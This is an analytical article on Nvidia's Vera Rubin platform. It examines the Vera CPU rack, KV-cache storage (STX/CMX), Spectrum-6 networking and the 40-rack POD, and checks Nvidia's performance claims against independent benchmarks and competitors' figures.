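Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and reward, uses the same cycle on a much larger scale. The model might make many attempts to repair the same bug, each in its own sandbox. CPUs run tests on every attempt, and GPUs then adjust the model's weights to make successful attempts more likely. Nvidia says some tests finish too late to influence the next adjustment, which wastes the tokens generated for those attempts. If 1,000 attempts run side by side and 1% are very slow, about ten will either delay the next adjustment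 or go to waste.

The argument that slow CPUs leave GPUs idle is therefore strongest for training. While a customer's agent waits for a tool, the GPUs can serve other people. The agent's KV cache still takes up memory, though, and the customer still has to wait.

### The Vera CPU

Vera succeeds Grace, the CPU in Nvidia's Blackwell racks. Nvidia designed Vera's 88 Olympus cores itself instead of licensing a core design from Arm, as it did for Grace. The cores run Arm software, so a buyer needs Arm versions of any programs compiled for x86, the instruction set of Intel's and AMD's server chips.

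An Olympus core can decode ten instructions per clock cycle. It also predicts which path a program will take at each branch and starts on the instructions along that path early, which saves time when the prediction is right. Compilers and interpreters for languages such as Python contain many branches, so accurate prediction matters a lot for agents' tools.

Each core can run two threads, or streams of instructions, by dividing its resources between them. Nvidia calls this spatial multithreading and says that threads on rival chips take turns instead. Cozma and Lam (2026) dispute this in *NVIDIA’s Vera Whitepaper Has a Thread Loose*, pointing out that Intel's and AMD's cores can also work on two threads at once, though the threads compete for more of the core's resources.

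All 88 cores are on one die and share 164 MB of cache. AMD spreads its cores over several dies, which makes it easier to fit more of them into a package but slows communication between cores on different dies. Nvidia accepted a lower core count to avoid those delays. Ian Buck told Tom's Hardware that this choice "will come at the cost of the legacy workload" (*Nvidia deep dives Vera CPU for AI data centers*).

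Vera's memory is LPDDR5X, a low-power type common in phones and laptops. Eight modules hold up to 1.5 TB and deliver 1.2 TB/s, or about 14 GB/s per core. Nvidia says this per-core rate is roughly three times that of traditional data centre CPUs, and that the memory typically uses less than 30 watts, compared with well over 100 for ordinary DDR5. Unlike Grace's memory, the modules are removable, so a technician can replace a faulty one. The link that connects Vera to its GPUs in the NVL72 can also join two Vera CPUs in one server.

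### Why Nvidia puts 256 CPUs in one rack

The rack has 32 liquid-cooled compute trays with eight CPUs each. Four Ethernet switch trays sit in the middle, with 16 compute trays above them and 16 below. The rack has up to 384 TB of memory, which Nvidia rounds to 400 TB, and about 300 TB/s of memory bandwidth. It also contains 64 BlueField-4 processors for networking and security, one for every four CPUs.

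Copper cables connect the compute trays to the switches. Copper can carry very fast signals only a short distance, and longer links need optical transceivers, which turn electrical signals into light and back. Patel and colleagues argue that the CPUs are packed so tightly to keep everything in the rack within reach of copper, and that the savings on transceivers more than cover the cost of liquid cooling. Placing the switches in the middle also keeps the longest cables short. The network spreads its links over all four switches, so data crosses only one switch between any two CPUs. Traffic that leaves the rack still needs optical links.

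Using copper instead of optical links inside the rack would save roughly $128,000 and 2 kilowatts. This estimate assumes that each BlueField-4 has one 800-gigabit connection, so that optical links would need 128 transceivers, one at each end of each link, and that each transceiver costs $1,000 and uses 15 watts. At $5,000 each, an estimate attributed to Morgan Stanley, the CPUs would cost about $1.3 million. Copper would save about a tenth of that, which is worthwhile but not enough to decide which rack a customer buys.

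Packing 256 Vera CPUs into one rack takes a lot of power. At the highest setting, each CPU uses 450 watts and its memory another 30, for a total of 123 kilowatts before counting the network. Operators can lower each CPU to 250 watts, which reduces the total to 72 kilowatts, but the cores would presumably run more slowly.

### Over 22,500 environments

Nvidia says one rack can run more than 22,500 sandboxes at once. This is simply the number of cores:

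256 CPUs × 88 cores = 22,528

One sandbox per core is a reasonable rule of thumb, since Nvidia says a single core often runs a test from start to finish. Each sandbox would have about 17 GB of memory, enough for most coding tasks. But the count doesn't measure how quickly the sandboxes run, and the same rule could be applied to any rack. An operator could run 45,056 sandboxes by giving each its own thread, or far more if most spend their time waiting for the model.

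Nvidia also claims over four times the capacity of an x86 rack. A quarter of the Vera rack's 22,528 cores is about 5,600, or 22 servers with two 128-core chips each. That is plausible for an ordinary rack, but Intel and AMD both offer much denser designs.

### Faster and more efficient than which chip?

At launch, Nvidia (2026) said that Vera delivers results "with twice the efficiency and 50% faster than traditional CPUs". CRN reported that Buck compared it with "today's modern x86 CPUs" without naming any. In its technical post on Vera, Nvidia identifies them as AMD's EPYC Turin and Intel's Xeon 6 Granite Rapids. Both are families of chips, so Vera's advantage depends on which model it is compared with.

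The Linux hardware site Phoronix published the first outside test of Vera in May (Larabel, 2026, *NVIDIA Vera CPU Benchmarks*). Larabel ran the tests at Nvidia's headquarters, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia offers restricted access to Vera CPU* reports that Nvidia limited them to the uses it intends for the chip. They included compiling code, compressing files and running Python, Java and databases. On average across the tests, Vera was about 10% faster than AMD's EPYC 9575F and 1.6 times as fast as Grace. HotHardware reports that Vera was 55% faster than Intel's Xeon 6980P.

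In July Nvidia published its own results from SPEC CPU 2026, a standard set of programs. Two Vera CPUs scored 925, while two EPYC 9755 chips scored 898. The next table compares the scores per chip and per core.

| Rival chip | Cores | Source | Speed of Vera, whole chip | Speed of Vera, per core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD EPYC 9575F | 64 | Phoronix | 1.1 times | 0.8 times |
| AMD EPYC 9755 | 128 | Nvidia | 1.03 times | 1.5 times |
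| Intel Xeon 6980P | 128 | Phoronix | 1.55 times | 2.3 times |

The per-core figures from Phoronix are rough because some programs don't use every core, so dividing by the core count understates the per-core performance of chips with more cores. In a build of the Linux kernel, for example, Vera had the best per-core result of all the chips.

Nvidia's 50% figure thus holds per core against the EPYC 9755 and per chip against the Xeon. The per-core comparison is fair for agents because a Vera core would finish a sandbox's work in two thirds of the time an EPYC core needs, so the user or the training run waits less. But the EPYC works on 128 sandboxes at once to Vera's 88, so both chips would do almost the same amount of work in an hour.

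The efficiency claim depends even more on which chip Vera is compared with. Larabel did not measure power, so the comparison has to use the chips' power ratings. The Xeon 6980P and EPYC 9755 are each rated at 500 watts. Adding 100 watts for memory brings each to 600, compared with 480 for Vera. On those figures, Vera does 1.9 times as much work per watt as the Xeon, close to Nvidia's claim, but only 1.3 times as much as the EPYC. Actual power use can differ a lot from these ratings.

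By the end of May, Nvidia had raised its speed claim from 1.5 to 1.8 times. Cozma and Lam, who write for the chip analysis site Chips and Cheese, praise the hardware but criticize the evidence for this number. They write that Nvidia's white paper presents four parts of SPEC under the new label "agentic benchmarks" and that Nvidia supports a 1.8-fold gain in reinforcement learning with an unlabelled pictogram. *Vera Delivers the Best of Both Worlds* (Coutand, 2026), on Nvidia's blog, contains the newest claims, which are that Vera supports 1.6 times as many agents per watt as the fastest x86 CPU and runs them twice as fast as the most energy-efficient one. These claims are more informative than the March claim because a buyer can see that the two advantages are over different CPUs.

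Vera's clearest advantage is in memory. In Larabel's test it reached 90% of its rated bandwidth, which Nvidia says was the highest share Phoronix had measured on any CPU. In October, Phoronix also tested Vera on scientific programs, including fluid dynamics and weather models. ServerNews' *NVIDIA Vera показал превосходство над чипами AMD и Intel в HPC-бенчмарках* (2026) reports that this test compared two Vera CPUs with a pair of each of the three chips in the table. According to the German site TweakPC, Vera did especially well in programs that need a lot of memory bandwidth. That helps scientific work, but it doesn't show that Vera has the same lead in a sandbox that mostly compiles code.

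### AMD and Intel respond

AMD and Intel accept that agents need many CPUs, and both emphasise the number of cores in a rack.

| Rack | CPUs | Cores |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Vera | 256 | 22,528 |
| AMD EPYC Turin | More than 140 | More than 27,000 |
| AMD EPYC Venice | More than 140 | More than 36,000 |
| Intel Xeon 6 | 128 | 16,384 |
| Intel Xeon 6+ | 128 | 36,864 |

AMD's *Agentic AI Needs Rack-Scale CPU Performance* (2026) estimates that a 100-kilowatt rack of 192-core Turin chips has 2.37 times the throughput of a Vera rack, and that a rack of Venice chips, Turin's successor, has 3.30 times. AMD had not tested Vera. According to its *Performance Projections Methodology* (2026), it multiplied its earlier measurements of Grace by 1.63, the average gain from Grace to Vera in Phoronix's test. It used this same factor for web servers, databases and other programs, which may have gained much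 more or much less.

One of AMD's results is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's measurements. AMD's model implies that, on an older version of SPEC, a server with two 192-core Turin chips does 1.88 times as much work as one with two Veras. In Nvidia's run of the new version, two 128-core Turin chips were 3% slower than two Veras. Even if performance grew in proportion to core count, two 192-core chips would do only 1.46 times as much work as two Veras. The different versions may explain part of the gap, but AMD's rack figures probably understate Vera's performance.

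AMD also projects that a 64-core Venice will be 27% faster per core than Vera, which would take away Vera's main advantage over AMD's larger chips. In July, an AMD executive said of Nvidia's Vera results, "I actually thought we were beating them by smaller numbers" (Roach, 2026, *AMD exec was ‘very happy’ to see Nvidia‘s Vera performance results*).

Intel announced its dense rack in June with the Xeon 6+, which has up to 288 small cores. *Intel and pals cram 36,864 CPU cores into a 100kW rack* describes a second design, with 128-core Xeon 6 chips, for agents that need quick responses. Nvidia built Vera for the same task. That design would have fewer cores per rack than Nvidia's, and slower ones if Phoronix's results are typical.

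### Who has bought Vera on its own

Oracle is the largest known customer for Vera as a stand-alone CPU. It plans to deploy hundreds of thousands of them, starting in 2026, according to Nvidia (2026). A hundred thousand would fill about 390 of Nvidia's 256-CPU racks, though Oracle has not said how many of its CPUs will be in those racks. Roach (2026) reported in *Nvidia and Oracle bring Vera CPU instances online in multi-gigawatt deployment* that by 28 October, Oracle's cloud customers could rent stand-alone Vera CPUs.

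The evidence for other large buyers is weaker. Buck personally delivered early Vera systems to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI in May and to Amazon's AWS in August, but these were samples, and SpaceXAI was still evaluating the chip for reinforcement learning. At the launch, Nvidia said it was working with Meta, Alibaba, ByteDance and CoreWeave to deploy Vera, but gave no quantities.

Nvidia also markets Vera for scientific computing. In November it announced another CPU rack, with 192 Vera CPUs connected by InfiniBand, for weather, climate and molecular simulations. The German climate computing centre DKRZ has chosen Vera for its next supercomputer, HLRE-5.

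Nvidia's forecast of nearly $20 billion in CPU revenue for the fiscal year includes the Grace and Vera chips inside GPU racks, so it is a poor measure of stand-alone CPU sales. In Tom's Hardware's *Analyst says Nvidia poised to capture two-thirds of the x86 server CPU*, Dean McCarron of Mercury Research says that Nvidia was already on track to deliver nearly 4 million CPUs in its GPU systems. At $5,000 each, those would make up almost all of the $20 billion, while 200,000 stand-alone CPUs would add $1 billion.

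## The BlueField-4 STX storage rack and the Spectrum-6 SPX network rack

While a CPU runs a tool for an agent, the agent's KV cache takes up memory that other users need. The system can leave the cache where it is, move it to cheaper storage, or delete it and recompute it when the tool finishes. Nvidia's STX rack provides the cheaper storage, keeping caches on flash, the type of memory in solid-state drives (SSDs). The SPX rack holds the switches that connect all the other racks, so it also determines how quickly a cache can return to a GPU.

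### The cache of a million-token context

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 61 layers and accepts up to a million tokens. If it used a common form of attention, with 8 key-value heads of 128 numbers each and two bytes per number, the formula for cache size given earlier would put its full-length cache at

2 × 61 × 8 × 128 × 2 × 1,000,000 ≈ 250 GB

This would nearly fill the 288 GB of HBM on a Rubin GPU. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the model's actual cache is about 2% of that size, or 5 GB. The model merges the keys and values of 4 neighbouring tokens in some layers and of 128 in others, and stores most of the result at 8-bit precision. A Vera Rubin NVL72 rack holding one copy of the weights in a 4-bit format would have room for about 80 contexts of a million tokens each with the common kind of cache, or about 4,000 with DeepSeek's.

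DeepSeek has since shrunk the cache further. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model that needs 890 bytes of GPU memory per token, or 0.9 GB for a million tokens. The amount of flash an operator needs therefore depends heavily on which model it runs.

### When loading beats recomputing

Recomputing a cache means running prefill again. A model does roughly two operations per token for each parameter it uses, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses 49 billion parameters for each token. A million tokens therefore require about 98 quadrillion operations, which would take a Rubin GPU 5.6 seconds at its peak FP8 speed, or 11 seconds at half that speed. Attention would add to that time.

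Loading time depends on the size of the cache and the speed of the connection. Each compute tray in an NVL72 has four GPUs and one BlueField-4 processor, which connects the tray to storage at 800 gigabits (100 gigabytes) per second.

| Cache for a million tokens | Size | Loading, one GPU at a time | Loading, all four GPUs at once | Recomputing at half of peak speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common attention design | 250 GB | 2.5 s | 10 s | 11 s |
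| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5 GB | 0.05 s | 0.2 s | 11 s |

A busy tray would gain almost nothing from stored caches with the common design, but loading a cache is about 50 times faster than recomputing it with DeepSeek's. Compression therefore makes flash much more useful, although it also lets more caches stay in faster memory.

Loading may not be worthwhile for short texts. *Building py-kvcache* (2026) measured the break-even point for a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with caches on an SSD. For a prompt of 8,000 tokens, loading was faster than recomputing only if the system could reuse at least 77.8% of the prompt. For 80,000 tokens, 7.8% was enough. Both figures come to about 6,200 tokens, which suggests that each load has a fixed delay that outweighs the time saved when less text is reused. The threshold varies with the GPU, the model and the drive. It also depends on the software. One program handled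 each piece of the cache separately, so loading was slow even when the drive was running at nearly full speed.

Storing a KV cache also has to cost less than the GPU time it saves. *An Internet for the KV Cache* (2026) compares the cost of storing and transferring a cache with the cost of prefill, and finds that which is cheaper depends on the model, the hardware and how often the cache is reused. *MatKV* (2025) gives a "ten-day rule" for when keeping a cache on an SSD becomes cheaper than recomputing it.

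A rough calculation gives a similar answer for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. At the $3.57 an hour that Ibarra and colleagues estimate for a Rubin GPU, 11 seconds of recomputing cost 1.1 cents. If flash costs 30 cents per gigabyte and lasts five years, storing 5 GB costs 0.08 cents a day. Keeping the cache pays off if someone uses it again within about two weeks. For a 250 GB cache, the limit would be less than seven hours. (This leaves out the servers and the network around the flash.)

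### Agents spend much of their time reloading

Agents reuse far more text than they add. *DualPath* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports on coding agents that took 157 turns on average. Their average context was 32,700 tokens, and each turn added only 429, so 98.7% of the context was already in the cache.

High cache reuse saves computation but creates a lot of traffic. In these traces, DeepSeek-V3.2 had to load about 22 GB of cache for every quadrillion operations. A Rubin GPU doing prefill at half its peak FP8 speed would need to load 190 GB per second, nearly eight times its share of the tray's BlueField-4 connection. More efficient attention can make the imbalance worse. The older DeepSeek-V3 needs only about 5 GB for the same amount of computation because it does more arithmetic per token.

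Wu and colleagues, some of whom work at DeepSeek, found that prefill machines were saturating their storage connections while decode machines barely used theirs. They sent part of the cache through the decode machines, then over the faster network between GPUs. This increased throughput by up to 1.87 times in offline work and 1.96 times on average in live service, without new storage hardware.

*TripleKV* (2026) reports that up to 76% of requests in its baseline system had to wait for an SSD before producing their first token. Current software usually evicts the cache that has gone unused longest. Tools often run longer than a cache survives in fast memory, so the software evicts an agent's cache shortly before the agent needs it again. *TripleKV* concludes that most of these misses are avoidable, for instance by fetching the cache before the tool finishes.

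### A new level between local drives and shared storage

Nvidia divides the places where a cache can be into numbered levels. The new one is called G3.5.

| Level | Hardware | Access time, according to Nvidia | Intended use |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | HBM on the GPU | Nanoseconds | Caches in active use |
| G2 | Server memory | 10–100 nanoseconds | Overflow and caches about to return to a GPU |
| G3 | SSDs in the server | Microseconds | Caches reused within a short time |
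| G3.5 | Flash shared over Ethernet | Not stated | Caches shared by many agents and GPUs |
| G4 | Ordinary shared storage | Milliseconds | Data that must last, such as logs and old sessions |

G3.5 should be a little slower than a local SSD because the data also has to cross the network. But it is larger, and it is shared, so an agent can resume on any GPU in the group of racks. With a cache on a local drive, the agent has to stay on one server or another server has to copy the data. When Huang presented the idea at CES in January, he promised an extra 16 TB per GPU, about 56 times its HBM. That is enough for 64 caches of a million tokens each if a cache takes up 250 GB, or 3,200 if it takes up 5 GB.

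Nvidia argues in a technical post that this level doesn't need much of what ordinary storage does. Companies must not lose customer records, so their storage systems keep extra copies and run consistency checks in the background, but if a KV cache is lost, the only loss is the time it takes to recompute it.

### BlueField-4, STX and CMX

BlueField-4 is a data processing unit (DPU), a network adapter with its own CPU that takes over housekeeping tasks from the server's main processor. It comes in two versions. The one in the NVL72's compute trays combines a ConnectX-9 network adapter with a 64-core Grace CPU and up to 128 GB of memory, according to Nvidia's datasheet. The storage version has the newer Vera CPU instead.

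STX is a storage reference design built around that second version. Nvidia supplies the design and the main chips, and companies such as Dell, IBM and VAST Data build products from it. Patel and colleagues count 16 boxes in a rack, each with two BlueField-4 units. Each unit has one Vera CPU and two ConnectX-9 adapters, so the rack has 32 CPUs and 64 adapters. If each adapter runs at 800 gigabits per second and the drives can keep up, the rack can send out 6.4 TB per second. That would saturate the storage connections of 64 compute trays, or about three and a half NVL72 racks.

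CMX, the context memory platform that Nvidia called ICMS in January, is the first use of STX and provides the G3.5 level. The STX rack design can also store ordinary company data.

When an agent's tool finishes, a cache on CMX returns to a GPU in several steps:

1. Nvidia's Dynamo software recognises that the start of the request matches text with a stored cache, and chooses a GPU for the request.
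2. DOCA Memos, a software kit that runs on BlueField-4, looks up the blocks of the cache by their keys. (These keys are labels for finding data, unrelated to the keys in attention.)
3. The BlueField-4 in the storage rack reads the blocks from flash and checks that they are intact.
4. It sends them over Ethernet by remote direct memory access (RDMA), which writes data into another machine's memory without involving its main CPU.
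5. The GPU runs prefill only on the new text and then starts to decode.

Ideally, the software starts moving the cache before the GPU needs it, which Nvidia calls prestaging. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches BlueField-4 STX storage architecture for agentic AI at GTC 2026* (2026) stresses that the transfer bypasses the host CPU, because the usual routes to server memory and SSDs pass through it and add delay.

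### Five times faster than what?

Nvidia (2026) claimed at the launch that CMX provides up to five times the tokens per second "compared with traditional storage". The baseline is therefore a system that already stores its caches, but on general-purpose shared storage. Nvidia's June overview of CMX repeats the figure without specifying the model, context length or storage system used in the comparison.

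The technical post attributes the gain to prestaging, which reduces the time GPUs spend waiting or recomputing. If the gain came entirely from shorter waits, the baseline GPUs must have been idle at least 80% of the time. An operator whose GPUs wait 20% of the time could gain at most 1.25-fold from eliminating those waits. Wu and colleagues nearly doubled a real system's throughput by making better use of its existing connections, which shows that slow loading can cut throughput by about half.

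A system that keeps no caches between turns would have to run prefill on all 32,700 tokens of the average agent's context instead of 429, or 76 times as many. Compared with such a system, a fivefold figure would be modest. The figure is therefore plausible for operators who handle old caches badly, but too high for those who already handle them well.

Nvidia also claims up to five times the power efficiency for CMX and four times for STX, but these figures have different baselines too. Both refer to the storage equipment, which uses much less power than the GPUs.

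Nvidia's storage benchmarks for Vera are the closest thing to a published test, but they cover only the processor. They show it ahead of an unnamed x86 chip by up to 1.43 times in encryption, 3.29 times in compression and 3.26 times in rebuilding lost data. The data was already in memory, with no drives or network involved, and Nvidia acknowledges that end-to-end tests are still necessary. The results also have little bearing on CMX, because Nvidia argues that nobody needs to rebuild a lost cache from redundant copies, and BlueField-4 has separate circuits for encryption and error checks.

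### Is CMX just a new name for storage servers?

Patel and colleagues call CMX "just another re-brand of storage servers". In their view, companies could already attach servers full of SSDs to their GPU servers, and the only difference is that CMX uses BlueField adapters instead of ConnectX ones.

Nvidia argues that KV caches are a new kind of data that requires its own equipment, and that the gain comes from designing processors, network and software together. NAND Research's *NVIDIA STX & CMX* (2026) largely agrees, saying that a separate level addresses real inefficiencies, although users have yet to confirm the gains in practice. It also warns that storage makers could find it harder to stand out from one another and could become dependent on Nvidia's plans. NAND Research works for technology companies, possibly including some of those it discusses.

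Patel and colleagues seem right that the hardware is ordinary flash drives behind a network adapter. The useful parts are the software that places each cache and the decision to drop expensive data protection. Neither requires BlueField-4. DeepSeek already keeps caches on SSDs with its own software, and its newest system guarantees that the main part of each cache survives for at least 72 hours.

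DeepSeek's experience also shows that different parts of one cache may belong on different levels. Nearly half of the data stored by its V4 system was for sliding-window attention, in which a layer uses only the last 128 tokens. That data is useful for only a few minutes, so V4.1 keeps it in a tenth of the servers' ordinary memory and recomputes it approximately when it is missing. This change and stronger compression of the rest cut long-term storage to an eighth. A lab with that much control over its model and software has less reason to buy CMX, but a cloud company that runs many customers' models may well prefer a finished product.

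STX systems were due from Nvidia's partners in the second half of 2026. CoreWeave, Mistral AI, Oracle and five other companies planned to use them for context memory.

### Why AI traffic comes in bursts

Cached data shares the data centre's networks with other traffic, most of it between GPUs. In training, thousands of GPUs each process part of the data, then exchange their results and wait for one another before the next step. During inference with a mixture-of-experts model spread over several GPUs, the GPUs make similar exchanges in every layer. The network is therefore nearly idle while the GPUs calculate and then suddenly full. Wu and colleagues observed such bursts at intervals of less than a millisecond.

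Every GPU has to wait for the slowest transfer, so rare delays matter a lot. If each of 1,000 transfers has a 0.1% chance of being late, the chance that at least one is late is 63%.

Ordinary Ethernet makes such delays likely because it usually assigns each stream of data to one of several paths by a fixed formula. This works well for thousands of small streams, which spread roughly evenly across the paths, but AI training has a few very large ones. If eight equal streams choose at random among eight paths, the chance that each gets its own path is about 1 in 400. Otherwise at least two streams share a path, and the exchange takes at least twice as long.

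### How Spectrum-X spreads the load

Spectrum-X is Nvidia's combination of Ethernet switches, network adapters and software for AI traffic. Its adaptive routing sends each packet along a path with little traffic at that moment, so a large stream can use all the paths at once. Packets may arrive out of order, so the receiving adapter puts the data in the right place.

Routing can't help when many senders target the same receiver, because all paths end at the same link. Spectrum-X handles this with congestion control, which signals the senders to slow down before queues build up. The network is also designed to be lossless, meaning that a switch that runs out of space pauses incoming traffic instead of dropping packets.

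The newest switch chip, Spectrum-6, has 512 lanes of 200 gigabits per second each, for a total of 102.4 terabits per second. An operator can group the lanes into 128 ports of 800 gigabits or use them separately. Separate lanes make much larger networks possible. In a network with two layers of switches, each lower switch uses half its ports for servers and half for the upper layer, so switches with k ports can connect

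k × k / 2

adapters at full speed. With 128 ports this gives 8,192 adapters, and with 512 ports it gives 131,072.

An operator can use the larger number without slowing down the adapters by building four parallel networks, called planes, and connecting one lane of each 800-gigabit adapter to each plane. Nvidia uses this method, Spectrum-X Multiplane, inside its CPU and storage racks. In a large data centre, it can remove the need for a third layer of switches, which would add cost and delay. If a link breaks, the adapter loses only a quarter of its bandwidth.

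Nvidia promises "nearly perfect effective bandwidth", but published measurements are scarce. In October 2024, Nvidia reported that the previous generation of Spectrum-X had reached 95% data throughput in xAI's Colossus supercomputer. It gave a figure of 60% for standard Ethernet, which is a weak baseline because rivals' AI switches also have adaptive routing.

### Co-packaged optics

On links too long for copper, a plug-in module at the front of the switch normally converts the electrical signals to light. The signals lose so much strength crossing the circuit board from the switch chip to the module that the module needs a signal processor to restore them. That processor uses a large part of the module's power.

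With co-packaged optics (CPO), the converters sit in the same package as the switch chip. The electrical signal travels a much shorter distance, so it doesn't need the extra processor. The lasers remain outside the package in replaceable units because they are sensitive to heat and tend to fail sooner than other parts. Each laser can supply several converters, so fewer lasers are needed.

At the launch, Nvidia claimed up to five times the optical power efficiency of plug-in modules and ten times the resiliency. At 15 watts per 800-gigabit module, as assumed earlier for the CPU rack, the 128 modules of a Spectrum-6 switch use about 1.9 kilowatts. The full fivefold gain would save about 1.5 kilowatts per switch.

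The saving for a whole site is smaller, because the network adapters in the servers still use plug-in modules. In a network with two layers of switches, each 800-gigabit connection from a GPU needs four converters, one in the adapter, two in the lower switch and one in the upper switch. If all four are plug-in modules, they use 60 watts in total. If the three in the switches use only 3 watts each, the total falls to 24 watts. A Rubin GPU has two such connections, so it would save 72 watts, or about 3% of the 2,400 watts that Chu and colleagues' figures imply for a GPU and its share of the CPU. This is a small but useful gain for a site that is short of power.

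The resiliency claim is harder to check. Plug-in modules use many separate lasers and have contacts that get dirty, so a switch with fewer of both should fail less often. But a technician can replace a faulty plug-in module in minutes, while a fault inside the package may mean replacing the whole switch. Ten times fewer failures might not mean ten times less capacity lost to repairs.

The best-known field data come from a competitor, Broadcom, which announced in October 2025 that Meta had run Broadcom's co-packaged switches for a million 400-gigabit port-hours without a single brief loss of connection. That is encouraging, but it equals only 114 years of operation for one port. By a standard statistical rule, the true failure rate could still be as high as three per million port-hours, or about one failure every three hours in a data centre with 100,000 ports.

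Nvidia also plans to use co-packaged optics for links between GPUs in later systems.

### InfiniBand and the competition

Buyers can fill the SPX rack with Nvidia's Quantum-X800 InfiniBand switches instead of Spectrum-6 Ethernet switches. InfiniBand was designed to be lossless, and its switches can add up results from many GPUs as the data passes through, which reduces traffic during training. InfiniBand suits a supercomputer that one organisation uses for large jobs. Cloud companies often prefer Ethernet because their staff and other equipment already use it and they can buy it from many suppliers, while Nvidia is the dominant supplier of InfiniBand.

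Even with InfiniBand, the platform would still use Ethernet. The CPU and storage racks use Spectrum-X internally, CMX relies on it to deliver caches, and the LPX racks exchange data with the GPUs over Ethernet. InfiniBand can therefore replace Ethernet mainly for traffic between GPUs in different NVL72 racks.

Broadcom is Nvidia's main competitor in switch chips. Its Tomahawk 6 also handles 102.4 terabits per second, began shipping in June 2025 and comes in a version with co-packaged optics. Companies such as Arista build switches from Broadcom's chips, and Cisco also makes a 102.4-terabit chip. Spectrum-6 therefore has no lead in speed. Nvidia's advantage is that it makes both the switches and the adapters and can tune them to work together. A customer who buys the parts separately has to do more of that tuning but can bargain over the price of each.

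## The 40-rack POD and its power supply

Nvidia's Vera Rubin POD is a group of 40 racks, of all five types, that the company describes as a single supercomputer. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* (2026) argues that Nvidia's basic unit is now the rack, and increasingly the POD, rather than the GPU or the server. Nvidia says the POD has 1,152 Rubin GPUs, nearly 20,000 dies, 1.2 quadrillion transistors, 60 exaflops of compute and 10 petabytes per second (PB/s) of scale-up bandwidth.

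### How many racks of each type?

The POD's 1,152 GPUs fill 16 NVL72 racks, at 72 per rack. At Nvidia's March specifications, those racks provide 57.6 exaflops and about 4.2 PB/s. The LPX racks must supply the remaining 2.4 exaflops and 5.8 PB/s, because the other three rack types have neither GPUs nor a scale-up network. Each LPX rack provides 0.315 exaflops and 0.64 PB/s, so nine or ten would bring both totals close to Nvidia's. Bajarin (2026), in *NVIDIA Is Expanding the AI Factory and Narrowing the Competitive Window*, counts over 2,500 LPUs in the POD, which suggests ten racks with 2,560 LPUs in total.

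| | 16 NVL72 racks | 10 LPX racks | Sum | Nvidia's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 57.6 exaflops | 3.2 exaflops | 60.8 exaflops | 60 exaflops |
| Scale-up bandwidth | 4.2 PB/s | 6.4 PB/s | 10.6 PB/s | 10 PB/s |

That leaves 14 racks for CPUs, storage and switches, and their mix is less certain. Bajarin counts roughly 1,400 Vera CPUs. The NVL72s contain 576 of them, a CPU rack holds 256 and an STX storage rack holds 32. Two combinations give 1,408:

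- three CPU racks and two STX racks, which leaves nine SPX network racks
- two CPU racks and ten STX racks, which leaves two SPX racks

The first looks more likely, because ten STX racks could send more than twice as much data as the storage connections of 16 NVL72s can receive. The number of dies also limits the options. A specification table in Mujtaba's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Achieves 40 Million Times More Compute In 10 Years* lists 1,296 chips in an NVL72, 576 of them memory stacks. The other 720 per rack make 11,520 across 16 racks, and the LPUs add 2,560. The same table implies six dies per Vera CPU, so a fourth CPU rack would push the total past 20,000.

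The figure of 1.2 quadrillion transistors must exclude memory, because the HBM4 alone would exceed it. Mujtaba gives 2.5 trillion transistors for the HBM4 of each Rubin GPU, which comes to 2.9 quadrillion for the POD.

### What the 60 exaflops add together

The exaflop total mixes number formats. The GPUs' 57.6 exaflops are in 4-bit NVFP4 and assume sparsity, while the LPUs' share is in 8-bit FP8. In FP8 without sparsity, the GPUs supply 20.2 exaflops and the whole POD about 23, which raises the LPX racks' share from 5% to 13%.

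The 10 PB/s bandwidth total is even less useful, since it adds up separate networks. Each of the POD's 16 NVL72s has its own NVLink network, which doesn't connect to the others, and the LPUs' own links join at most four racks in the design that Patel and colleagues describe. All other traffic travels over Ethernet or InfiniBand. The GPUs' connections to that outside network add up to about 0.46 PB/s, less than a twentieth of the total. A program therefore has to treat the POD's 1,152 GPUs as a cluster of 16 processors, each made up of 72 GPUs.

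This matters most for the constant traffic between GPUs and LPUs. Huang said in the keynote that the Ethernet connection between them uses a special mode that roughly halves the delay (Nvidia, *Transcript*, 2026).

The POD also has too few LPX racks for one of Nvidia's examples, the two-trillion-parameter model behind the claim of 35 times the tokens per megawatt. That model needs about 16 LPX racks, so an operator would have to use some from a second POD or wait for the LP35 chip.

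### What a buyer can change

The POD is a reference design, and few customers are likely to copy it exactly. Huang advised operators whose work is mostly high-throughput to buy only Vera Rubin racks. He said those with a lot of coding and other valuable work should add Groq to "maybe 25%" of the data centre and leave the rest as it is. He seems to mean that a quarter of the site would get LPX racks alongside its GPUs, not that a quarter of all racks or chips would be Groq's. In a site with 64 NVL72s, that quarter would contain 16 of them, which would need ten LPX racks at the POD's ratio of 10 LPX racks to 16 NVL72s.

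Customers can also leave out most of the platform. On its product page for the Nvidia Vera Rubin NVL72, the server maker Gigabyte offers a cluster of eight NVL72s and 12 management racks, with the buyer's choice of switches and storage. Patel and colleagues expect the largest cloud companies to replace Nvidia's BlueField processors with their own network cards. The rack design used for CPUs and storage can instead hold up to 256 Rubin GPUs on eight-GPU boards, or other kinds of accelerator.

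Bajarin thinks the new racks matter because they fill the niches through which rivals had hoped to enter Nvidia's data centres. They can only keep those rivals out if customers buy them, and he considers it an open question how many CPU and Groq racks customers will buy for each GPU rack.

### One rack design for everything

All five types use the third generation of MGX, Nvidia's standard rack. It comes in two versions, both with a spine of copper cables at the back. In the NVL version, the spine carries NVLink. In the ETL version, it carries either Ethernet, for the CPU and storage racks, or the direct links between LPUs. All five types have the same or nearly the same frames, cooling pipes, power shelves and cable cartridges, so more than 80 suppliers can make parts for every type.

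An operator can therefore plan a hall before deciding exactly which racks will go into it, but any position that might later hold an NVL72 needs enough power and cooling for one, even if it holds a rack of switches for now.

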